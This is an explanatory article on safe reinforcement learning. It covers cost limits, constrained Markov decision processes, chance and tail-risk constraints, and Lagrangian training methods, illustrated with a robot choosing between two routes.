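# Safe reinforcement learning with skill-based risk planning: how constraint violations are limited during training and deployment

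## Background: learning by trial and error, costs, skills and violations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving a number that scores the result. It has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, and engineers also use it to control robots and manage energy systems. Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep harmful events rare, both during training and after deployment. For example, a robot learning to walk will fall over, and some falls break the robot or hurt a bystander.

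### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent's control, then returns a reward and a new state. For a walking robot, the state might hold the joint angles and speeds, the action might be a set of motor torques, and the reward might be the distance covered since the previous time step. An episode is the sequence of time steps from a starting position until the robot arrives, falls or runs out of time.

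An agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy may be random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. In modern systems the policy is typically a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network so that actions that led to good results become more likely.

"Good results" needs a definition that looks past the next step, since a robot that lunges forward gains distance now and falls a moment later. The usual one is the discounted return, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

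G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later than another counts about 37% as much, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. Because both the policy and the world can be random, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

A Markov decision process describes all this mathematically, using a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′|s, a) of reaching each next state s′ from state s after action a, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. For example, a robot's state must include both its angle of lean and how fast that angle is changing, because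 two robots may both lean five degrees while one is righting itself and the other is toppling. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the transition probabilities at first and has to learn what its actions do by taking them.

### A second signal for harm

In safe reinforcement learning, the environment returns a cost along with the reward. The cost is positive when something unsafe happens and zero otherwise. An event that breaks the safety requirement, such as a fall, is called a violation. If each violation has a cost of 1, the total cost is the number of violations.

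Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced a widely known set of test environments that keep reward and cost separate. Simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes in cluttered spaces that contain fragile vases and moving obstacles. The robots earn reward for progress on the task and incur cost for unsafe contact. One argument for separating the two is that a safety requirement usually has a level at which it is satisfied, beyond which more caution has no benefit, whereas more reward is always better. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that costs carry over between tasks more easily than rewards do. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is assembling.

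A separate cost protects only against the events its designer thought to count. Some of these environments contain a vase that the robot can hit without adding to the cost, so a policy could break the vase every time and still have a total cost of zero.

When cost is a separate signal, the designer can express a requirement as a cost limit d, the largest expected total cost that a policy may incur. A Markov decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process, and it is the standard formal setting for safe reinforcement learning.

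### Why a penalty leaves the number of violations open

A designer can also skip the second signal and subtract a penalty from the reward. The agent then maximises the sum of r − w·c, where c is the cost and w is a penalty weight fixed before training. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the *Safety Gym* test environments illustrates the difficulty of fixing the weight in advance with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is the most profitable policy, even after the fines. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training procedure raise or lower the fine until the car meets it.

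The weight w sets how much reward makes up for a given amount of harm. The resulting number of violations depends on how much reward the risky behaviour offers, how hard the hazards are to avoid and how well the learning goes, none of which the designer knows in advance. Small changes in the weight can have large effects. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle. With a penalty weight of 1 it earned a lot of reward but incurred very high costs, while with a weight of 5 it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar jump in a task with lava to avoid. Among weights from 0 to 1, even the smallest non-zero one, 0.01, cut visits to the lava nearly to their minimum, so the weight gave almost no control over the rate. This was partly because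 of how the algorithm combined its signals. Applying the weights to the advantages (how much better than average each attempt did) instead of to the raw rewards gave a smoother response.

A designer can often find a penalty weight that works by trial and error, but this can take several training runs. In an example from *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be set to zero, and a systematic search needed seven full training runs to find an acceptable weight. In reinforcement learning on a physical robot, the robot would fall during each of those runs.

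Sometimes no penalty weight gives the right solution. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5. If a penalty with weight w replaces the limit, the problem becomes minimising cos x + w·sin x. For any w below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For any w above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is at its maximum. At w = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no weight gives x = π/6.

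*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compared penalties with constraints in heating and cooling control, where every room had to stay within a comfort band. When the controller planned with a model of the building, a penalty gave practically the same result as a strict constraint, provided its weight was above the shadow price. The shadow price is the extra energy and emissions needed to meet the requirement a little more fully, and it varied from building to building. The weight that did best on the training buildings scored 3.9% worse than the strict constraint on 48 unseen ones. With a lower weight, discomfort was about 43 times as high in the unseen buildings as in the training set. A designer with a good model can set the weight very high to be safe. A learning agent has less room to do this, as the circling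 robot's weight of 5 showed. In the heating and cooling study, a learned policy with a fixed penalty never came to satisfy the comfort requirement.

### Violations while learning and violations in use

"Fewer violations" can refer to two quantities, which papers often fail to distinguish. One is the total number of violations during training, summed over every intermediate policy the agent tried. The other is the violation rate of the finished policy after learning has stopped, such as how often a trained robot falls per episode.

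A method that causes fewer violations during training can cause more in deployment. Suppose robot A falls in half of its first 1,000 practice crossings of a room and in 1% of the next 9,000, for a total of 590 falls. Robot B practises more cautiously and falls in 3% of all 10,000 crossings, for a total of 300. If both robots keep their latest fall rates in service, their total falls, including those in training, will be equal after another 14,500 crossings, and B will have more from then on. Which robot is preferable depends on how long it will work and where it practised.

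Papers differ in whether they report violations during training, violations by the trained policy, or both. *SPoRt* (2025) starts from a base policy whose conventional training involved several violations, but leaves them out of its results because only the final version of that policy matters there. That is reasonable if the crashes happen in a simulator, but crashes on a physical robot cost money. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, include training violations, plotting reward against their running total over a million steps of online training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) reports both quantities, which can differ widely. One of its policies learned entirely from recorded data, so it never acted during training and had zero violations. The same kind of policy, with a mechanism added to correct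 dangerous behaviour, had an average violation rate of 0.116 when tested on a car-navigation task.

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's cost alongside the average cost per step over all of training. They acknowledge that this average can hide a very unsafe start if the run is very long, and that a run alternating between safe and dangerous phases can have the same average as a steady one.

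### Why learning itself is dangerous

Violations are hard to limit during training because the agent learns what an action does by taking it. An agent that always repeated its best-known behaviour would never discover anything better, so learning algorithms include some exploration, often by occasionally choosing a random action. OpenAI gives the example of a factory arm that starts by flailing at random, before it has any information about how this affects people nearby.

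In a standard teaching example, an agent keeps falling off a cliff during training even after it has found the best route. The agent walks across a grid beside the cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for stepping over the edge. Q-learning, a common algorithm, learns that the shortest path runs right along the edge. That path is safe for an agent that always follows it, but while the agent is still exploring, it takes a random step 10% of the time, and some of those steps take it over the edge.

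An agent needs many trials to show that a danger is rare. It needs about 300 crossings without a fall to conclude with 95% confidence that a route causes a fall less than 1% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, 300 crossings would produce about 30 falls. The agent would have good reason to suspect the danger long before the last crossing, but its direct evidence would be the falls it had already had.

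An agent can avoid real violations during training by practising in a simulator. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares this approach with learning in the real environment, on a task where driving onto grass counted as unsafe. A conventional algorithm that learned in the real environment spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass during training. Methods that trained inside a learned simulator spent none, because the agent never acted in the real environment while it learned. The conventional algorithm's finished policy still drove onto grass some of the time, which is unsurprising because its training maximised reward without separately accounting for violations. Accidents in a simulator are harmless, but the simulation must be accurate enough for the learned behaviour to work outside it. Ray and colleagues expect that to be difficult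 wherever people are part of the environment.

### Skills, and a room with two routes

A skill is a sequence of actions that the agent chooses as a single decision, such as ten motor commands that together make a robot take a stride or turn left. With skills of this length, the agent makes 100 decisions over 1,000 steps instead of 1,000. In Zhang and Guo's method, Safe Skill Planning, a neural network learns such sequences from recorded demonstrations and represents each one as a short list of numbers, which a second network turns back into motor commands. Choosing skills also changes the safety problem. If the seventh command in a sequence will tip the robot over, the fall has to be predicted before the first command runs, or the sequence has to be interrupted partway.

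A small example will serve for comparing methods. A robot has to cross a room and can take either of two routes:

| Route | Average reward per crossing | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 10% |
| Long | 6 | 1% |

The reward figures already account for crossings that end in a fall. Each fall has a cost of 1 and ends the crossing, so the expected number of falls per crossing equals the chance of a fall. The robot's owner allows at most 0.05 expected falls per crossing. The robot may choose its route at random, with any probabilities the designer chooses. It has none of the numbers in the table when training starts.

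A designer can add protection at several points in this process. One option is to include the cost limit in the agent's learning objective, so that the policy itself becomes safer as training goes on. A learned predictor can also warn of a fall by estimating from the current state how likely an action is to cause one. A shield checks each action and stops or replaces a dangerous command before it reaches the motors. The point of intervention affects when the protection takes effect. In Chen and colleagues' study of building control, a controller that corrected every action with the help of a model met the comfort requirement from the start, while a policy trained with an adjustable penalty started worse but overtook it with longer training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) aims to cover both training and deployment, and its guarantee requires a suitable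 rule for when to intervene and a learner that comes close to the best policy. Zhang and Guo add protection when the robot chooses a skill. Before the robot commits to a whole sequence of commands, their program compares candidate sequences by predicted risk and searches for a safer one.

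## Writing safety as a constraint: cost limits, violation probabilities and tail risk

The robot's owner allows at most 0.05 expected falls per crossing, which is a limit on an average. The owner could instead have required no falls at all or capped the damage in the worst 1% of crossings. These requirements lead to different mathematical problems, and the best policy for one can be unacceptable under another.

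### Maximising reward under a cost limit

The standard reference on constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem in its usual form:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Each sum runs over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. E is the expected value over the randomness in the starting state, policy and environment. Some problems have several costs, each with its own limit, for example one for falls and another for battery use.

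The limit applies to the policy that solves the problem, and the policies an agent tries while learning may exceed it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that methods that limit total cost usually aim to satisfy the limit once training has converged. Methods that also aim for safety during training typically limit the cost of each step.

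### Solving the problem with visit frequencies

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and there are few enough states, a linear programme finds the best policy exactly. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits. The policy's own probabilities do not fit this form, because the chance of reaching a state at step ten depends on products of the probabilities at earlier steps. The solution is to work with how often the policy takes each action in each state:

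q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) ]

Here 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so q is a discounted count of visits. Researchers call it the occupancy measure, and *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) defines it in this way. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these counts, which gives the linear programme:

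maximise Σ r(s, a) · q(s, a)

subject to Σ c(s, a) · q(s, a) ≤ d

Σₐ q(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) · q(s′, a′) for every state s

q(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

The third line requires visits to each state s to equal the probability μ(s) of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from all states s′. Without this line, the programme could assign more visits to a rewarding state than the robot could actually make.

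The solution gives the policy π(a|s) = q(s, a) / Σ q(s, a′), where the sum covers all actions a′ in state s. If the counts for a state are 3 for "left" and 1 for "right", the robot goes left 75% of the time in that state. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, multiply every count by 1 − γ so that the counts add up to 1. The cost limit must then be scaled the same way, so a limit of 5 becomes 0.05 when γ = 0.99.

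Because a learning agent has to estimate the transition probabilities, Jiang and Ye count a learned policy as successful if its reward is within ε of the best and its cost exceeds the limit by no more than ε. The number of variables is another obstacle, because the programme needs one for every action in every state. A robot with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, has ten billion states. For such robots, designers instead use algorithms that adjust a neural network.

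### Why the best policy may be random

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy that is deterministic, but with a cost limit the best policy may need randomness. The counts that satisfy the balance equations form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear programme always has a best solution at a corner. The cost limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners, each on an edge between a policy that satisfies the limit and one that breaks it, so the policy at a new corner is a random mixture of the two.

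A policy needs at most a little randomness to be optimal. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with M limits has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. With one limit and finitely many states, the robot therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

The limit also rules out the usual way of solving a Markov decision process, which works backwards from the end and picks the best action in each state separately. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes that the equations behind that method no longer hold. The risk a robot can take in one room without exceeding the limit depends on the risk it takes in all the others.

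The two-route example shows randomisation at work. The robot makes a single decision, so the only unknown is the probability p of taking the short route:

maximise 10p + 6(1 − p)

subject to 0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) ≤ 0.05

Reward rises with p, so the best policy uses the largest p that the limit allows. The constraint simplifies to 0.09p ≤ 0.04, which gives p = 4/9 and an average reward of about 7.78. Without randomness, the robot would have to take the long route every time and earn 6.

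In 900 crossings, this policy takes the short route about 400 times and falls 40 times, and it takes the long route about 500 times and falls 5 times. The 45 falls are exactly 5% of the crossings, which is the permitted rate. The optimal policy uses the short route on nearly half of all crossings even though that route causes falls at twice the permitted rate. This may satisfy an owner who cares about the average, but a person who lives beside the short route faces a 10% chance of a fall each time the route is used.

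### Expected falls and the probability of a fall

In this example, expected falls and the probability of a fall are the same number. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, prove the general result. In their set-up, an episode ends when it reaches an error state, such as a fall, and the agent then incurs a cost of 1. An episode without an error costs nothing. The total cost C is therefore either 0 or 1, and without discounting:

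E[C] = 1 · P(fall) + 0 · P(no fall) = P(fall)

The equality fails if the robot gets up and walks on. If it falls ten times in one episode out of 200 and never in the others, the expected number of falls per episode is 0.05, but the probability of any fall is only 0.005. A designer who cares about that probability can limit it directly with what researchers call a chance constraint:

P(a violation occurs at some step of the episode) ≤ δ

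Such limits are hard to optimise directly. Wachi and colleagues describe a common substitute, which is to limit the expected number of violations. The probability of at least one violation is never larger than this number, so keeping the number below 0.05 also keeps the probability below 0.05. But this can be stricter than necessary, by a factor of ten in the example with ten falls.

A chance constraint doesn't count the violations in an episode. If the robot continues after hitting a wall, one collision and fifty are treated alike, so after the first the robot has no reason to avoid the rest. Ending the episode at the first violation removes this problem but affects the reward. A robot that earns a point per step loses all its later points by falling, while one that loses a point per step, like the agent walking beside the cliff, can reduce its losses by falling early unless the penalty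 for falling is large enough.

Discounting also breaks the equality. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts for only about 0.049, so a robot that always falls at that step satisfies a discounted limit of 0.05, although its probability of falling is 100%. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses no discounting in its chance constraints because a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

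Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the undiscounted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state but still discount the reward. They note that the best policy may then need to remember the past. Suppose a robot reaches the same risky shortcut at step 10 and again at step 200. The reward for taking it is smaller at step 200, but a fall still counts in full, so the robot does better to take its risks early. A policy that depends only on the robot's current state cannot distinguish the two visits.

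For robots that run continuously rather than in separate episodes, *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) limits the average cost per step over an infinitely long run. Late violations keep their full weight, but any finite number of early ones has no effect on the average. For example, a robot that falls 1,000 times in its first week and never again has a long-run fall rate of zero.

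### Limits at every state

An average over starting positions can hide the dangerous ones. Suppose half of all crossings begin on a dry floor, where the robot never falls, and half on a wet floor, where it falls 10% of the time. The overall rate is 5%, so the policy meets the owner's 5% limit even though every crossing that starts on the wet floor has twice the permitted risk.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, observed this effect in a simulated double pendulum where the task conflicted with the safety requirement. Policies trained with an average limit favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They satisfied the limit on average, but cost varied widely between runs. The pendulum's motion involved no randomness, so chance events during a run did not cause the variation.

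A designer can prevent such averaging by applying the limit to each starting state separately, or to every state the robot encounters. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, use a constraint on the policy's next action:

P(the next action causes a violation | s) ≤ ε for every state s

This protects the robot on the wet floor, but small risks add up over a long episode. If every step has a 0.1% chance of causing a first violation, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping the risk for the whole episode at 5% would require a limit of about 0.005% per step. A limit at every state can also be impossible to satisfy. If the robot is toppling, every available action may lead to a fall.

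### A budget that no episode may exceed

A stricter requirement is that the total cost stays within the limit in every episode, apart from events of probability zero:

P( Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d ) = 1

Mathematicians say that such a constraint holds almost surely. It suits costs that build up in small amounts, such as the seconds a robot spends too close to a person. It works badly in the two-route example, where a fall costs 1 and can happen on either route. Any limit below 1 forbids both routes, and a limit of 1 or more permits everything because the crossing ends at the first fall.

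Sootla and colleagues enforce the requirement by treating d as a budget and adding the unspent part, z, to the state that the policy observes:

z₀ = d and zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ

The remainder is divided by γ because later costs count for less, so the same remainder covers more of them. Without discounting, as in Sootla and colleagues' experiments, z is the budget minus the cost so far. A robot with a budget of 30 seconds near people can then pass close by when it has 25 seconds left and keep its distance when it has 2. An ordinary policy would have to behave the same way in both cases.

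Once z falls below zero, the method replaces the usual reward with a penalty. In theory the penalty is infinite, so the best policy stays within the cost limit whenever it can. In practice the penalty is finite, and a policy can still gain by exceeding the limit if the task reward is large enough. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 on the double pendulum reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 increased that number again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in training.

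On a single-pendulum swing-up task, all test runs of the method's finished policies stayed within a budget of 30, while policies trained with an average limit exceeded it in some runs. A test of 100 runs without a violation is good evidence, but it rules out only violation rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, which falls far short of showing that the budget holds with probability one. In the more complicated Safety Gym environments, a few of the method's runs exceeded the budget, and policies with an average limit exceeded it regularly. The method does not address violations during training.

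On the double pendulum, a policy that could not see its remaining budget left much of it unused and did considerably worse at the task. Seeing the remaining budget also allowed one policy to work with several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy on starting budgets between 5 and 100, and it respected budgets of 40 and 80 better than a policy trained only on 60 did. Wachi and colleagues note that constraints that must hold with probability one usually increase safety but reduce reward.

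### Measuring the worst cases

Measures of tail risk fall between an average and an absolute limit, and describe the runs with the highest costs. Suppose one robot causes damage of 1 in every run, while another causes damage of 100 in one run out of 100 and none in the rest. Their average damage is the same, but the second robot can do a hundred times as much damage in a single run.

Chow and colleagues define two measures for a total cost Z and a confidence level α, such as 0.99. The value at risk (VaR) is the smallest amount that the cost stays within with probability at least α:

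VaRα(Z) = min { z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α }

Requiring this value to be at most b is the same as requiring that the cost exceed b with probability at most 1 − α, so it is another form of chance constraint. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst 1 − α of runs. The formula below gives this average even when several runs have the same cost:

CVaRα(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }

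For the second robot at α = 0.95, the worst 5 runs in 100 have costs of 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the CVaR is 20.

| Measure | Damage of 1 in every run | Damage of 100 in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of any damage | 100% | 1% |
| VaR at 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 1 | 100 |

The average is the same for both robots. The second looks safer by probability of damage and by VaR, because neither measure depends on how bad the worst 1% of runs are. Only the CVaR shows the rare large loss.

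CVaR still averages over the tail, so damage of 10,000 once in a million runs has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.99, the same as constant damage of 1. Estimating CVaR also takes many runs, since the worst 1% of 1,000 runs is only ten runs. A hazard that occurs once in 10,000 runs will probably not appear in those 1,000. When Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a CVaR limit as an approximation to an absolute one, a significant number of runs still went over budget.

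If every fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the CVaR depends only on the probability of a fall, so a CVaR limit adds nothing to a chance constraint. The limit becomes useful when a fall down the stairs has a higher cost than a stumble.

Variance in return is a poor substitute for any of these measures, because a policy that fails consistently can have low variance. In a grid world studied by Geibel and Wysotzki, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance in its return than one that headed for the goals as fast as possible.

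### Who supplies the cost and the limit

People have to choose both the cost function and the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki consider a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return measures the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in the same sum when lives are at stake. They let the user set the acceptable probability of an error. In their experiments, Sootla and colleagues set the limit to the average cost of an agent trained without any constraint. This is convenient for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't show that the amount is acceptable. Zhang and Guo's Safe Skill Planning has no numerical limit d.

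Writing the cost function can be harder than choosing the limit d. In a simulator for diabetes treatment, Kwon and colleagues compute the cost from predicted blood sugar over the next two hours, weighting dangerously low levels more heavily than high ones. They add penalties for overly frequent interventions, which burden the patient. They also checked that the total cost agreed with standard clinical measures, such as the share of time a patient spends in the healthy range. Without this check, a doctor would have little basis for choosing d, because a unit of the cost has no obvious medical meaning.

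Slack and colleagues doubt that designers can write such a function for every household task. A robot may safely drop a sponge but not a cast-iron pot full of boiling water, and it could cause harm with the pot in many other ways. They propose that people label recorded behaviour as safe or unsafe and that the robot learn from these examples.

If the cost leaves out a hazard, like the vase that a robot could hit at no cost, a stricter limit can make that hazard worse. Suppose the long route in the example passes a play area, where the robot bumps into a child on 2% of crossings, and the cost counts only falls. Under the limit of 0.05, the robot takes the long route on 5/9 of its crossings and bumps into a child on about 1.1% of all crossings. If the owner tightens the limit to 0.01, the robot always takes the long route. Falls then drop from 5% to 1% of crossings, but collisions rise from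 about 1.1% to 2%.

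## Training under a cost limit

Solving a linear programme is impractical for most learning robots, so most algorithms for constrained problems turn the cost limit back into a penalty and adjust its weight during training. Others follow *Constrained Policy Optimization* and restrict each policy update so that the new policy's predicted cost stays within the limit.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

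Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost. The Lagrangian combines the two:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost above the limit. The best policy is the one that maximizes the lowest value L can take over all λ. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound. If it stays within the limit, the lowest value is J(π), reached at λ = 0. Maximizing the lowest value of L therefore solves the constrained problem.

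Algorithms reverse the order, setting the price first and then looking for the best policy at that price. With λ fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, because λd is a constant. Let D(λ) be the largest value of L(π, λ) that any policy reaches. It is never lower than the best reward available within the limit, since L is at least J(π) for every policy that respects the limit. The closest estimate comes from the λ that makes D(λ) smallest. The slope of D is d − J_C, where J_C is the cost of the best policy at the current price, so a downhill step of size η gives the update:

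λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily cost is penalized, rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. In the textbook version, the algorithm fully retrains the policy after each change to the multiplier. Most practical algorithms, known as primal-dual methods, improve the policy only slightly between changes.

### When a price is enough

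Reversing the order can change the result. The difference between the smallest D(λ) and the best reward within the limit is called the duality gap. In the earlier example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, the true minimum is 0.866, but the best lower bound that any penalty weight gives is 0.5.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that this loss does not occur in constrained Markov decision processes if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The proof uses the fact that for any two policies there is a third whose visit frequencies are a weighted average of theirs, so its reward and cost are the same weighted averages. The cos x problem has no such mixtures. If the designer could toss a coin between x = 0 and x = π/2, sin x and cos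 x would both average 0.5, and the gap would close.

In the two-route example, the short route scores 10 − 0.10λ and the long route 6 − 0.01λ, leaving out the constant λd. They tie at λ = 4/0.09, or about 44.4. At that value, D(λ) is 7.78, which equals the best average reward within the limit. This λ is also the shadow price of the limit, so raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 falls per crossing would add about 0.44 to the average reward. Slater's condition holds because the long route causes only 0.01 falls per crossing, which is below the limit. If the owner set the limit at 0.005, no policy could meet it, and λ would rise forever.

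The theorem assumes that the agent can use any randomised policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ, so γ = 0.99 multiplies the error in this bound by 100. They concede that most networks in use don't meet the result's requirements, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. In their test, an agent had to cross one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The duality gap vanished when an exact planner found the best policy for each penalty weight. It grew when the policy had to treat neighbouring squares alike, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn the task.

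Uncertainty about the environment can make the duality gap positive again. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, where the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a range. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

### A price that never settles

A zero duality gap means that the best multiplier λ gives the right value of D, but a policy trained with that multiplier may still break the cost limit. At λ = 44.4 both routes are equally good, so a policy that picks either one is optimal, though only a particular mixture of the two meets the limit exactly.

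Suppose the agent always takes the better route at the current price, with η = 100 and λ starting at 0. Each update on the short route adds 100 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 5 to λ, and each update on the long route subtracts 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4. The agent takes the short route for the first nine updates, until λ reaches 45. It then repeats this cycle:

| λ | 45 | 41 | 46 | 42 | 47 | 43 | 48 | 44 | 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
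| Route | long | short | long | short | long | short | long | short | long |

After the ninth update, λ is back at 45. Over the cycle, four policies have a fall rate of 10% and five have a rate of 1%, so the average is exactly 5%. The average reward is 7.78, the best possible. But each short-route policy falls at twice the allowed rate, and the robot's owner gets whichever policy is current when training stops.

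The start of training is worse. If the robot makes 100 crossings per update, it falls about 90 times in the first nine updates, twice the 45 that the limit allows. The later cycles meet the limit on average but never make up for those extra falls. The method can't avoid the extra falls, because λ is η times the accumulated excess cost, and the excess has to accumulate before λ is high enough to change the robot's behaviour. With η = 1,000, the robot switches after a single update on the short route, but it then alternates between the routes as before, while λ swings between 10 and 90.

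Many convergence theorems for primal-dual methods apply to the average of the policies. To use such a guarantee, the designer must store every policy from training and pick one at random for deployment. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that this takes a lot of memory and that the limit then holds only on average over the random pick. In the example, the owner has a 4/9 chance of getting a robot that falls on 10% of its crossings.

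### Damping the price

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the multiplier update as a form of control that engineers know well. A controller that reacts only to the running sum of past errors is called an integral controller, and it tends to respond late. The cost has to stay above the limit for some time before the price is high enough, and the price then stays high after the cost has come down. Their remedy is to add two terms:

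I ← max(0, I + J_C − d)

λ ← max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − previous J_C))

The proportional term, with strength K_P, responds immediately to the amount by which the cost currently exceeds the limit. The derivative term, with strength K_D, raises the penalty weight when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero essentially recovers the ordinary update, with K_I as its step size.

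Stooke and colleagues tested PID control of the Lagrange multiplier in Safety Gym, where episodes last 1,000 steps. They measured violations during training by summing how far each successive policy's cost exceeded the limit. On a button-pressing task with a four-legged, 12-joint robot, the ordinary update made the cost oscillate around limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and adding the proportional term damped the oscillations. Raising the integral gain, K_I, alone also damped them, but large values made the multiplier jump between extremes and the robot earned less reward. With the derivative term, the cost approached the limit more slowly and did not overshoot.

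None of this would help in the two-route example, where the agent jumps from one route to the other however smoothly λ changes. A common way to make the agent mix the routes is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. With a bonus of weight 1, the probability of taking the short route becomes 1/(1 + e^(0.09λ − 4)), which falls gradually as λ rises. The same update with η = 100 now settles at λ ≈ 46.9, giving a single policy that takes the short route 4/9 of the time and meets the limit exactly.

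### Counting violations that cannot cancel

Researchers measure how an algorithm behaves during learning by its regret, a running total of its shortfalls. For the constraint, there are two versions:

weak: Σ (J_C(πₖ) − d)

strong: Σ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d)

Here πₖ is the policy in episode k. Over one cycle of the two-route example, the weak total is 4 × 0.05 − 5 × 0.04 = 0, and the strong total is 0.20. As training continues, the weak total stops growing, while the strong total rises by 0.20 every nine updates. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that driving very cautiously in one episode does not undo a crash in the episode before.

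"Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs" gave the first practical primal-dual algorithm whose strong regret provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes K. The algorithm damps the oscillations by adding an entropy bonus for the policy and a term that pulls λ towards zero. It also uses optimistic estimates for rarely tried actions, so that the agent explores them. The regret bound grows as K^0.93, so the bound on the average violation per episode shrinks only as K^−0.07. Halving that average bound takes roughly 20,000 times as many episodes.

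The theorem guarantees that the share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size goes to zero. It still allows violations in some episodes. Without further assumptions these can't be ruled out, because the agent learns what an action does by taking it.

In Müller and colleagues' simulations, with five states and five actions, the ordinary algorithm kept breaking the limit throughout. A larger learning rate made the oscillations faster but not smaller. Stooke and colleagues had found that a larger rate did shrink them, perhaps because they raised only the multiplier's rate, while Müller and colleagues used one rate for both the policy and the multiplier.

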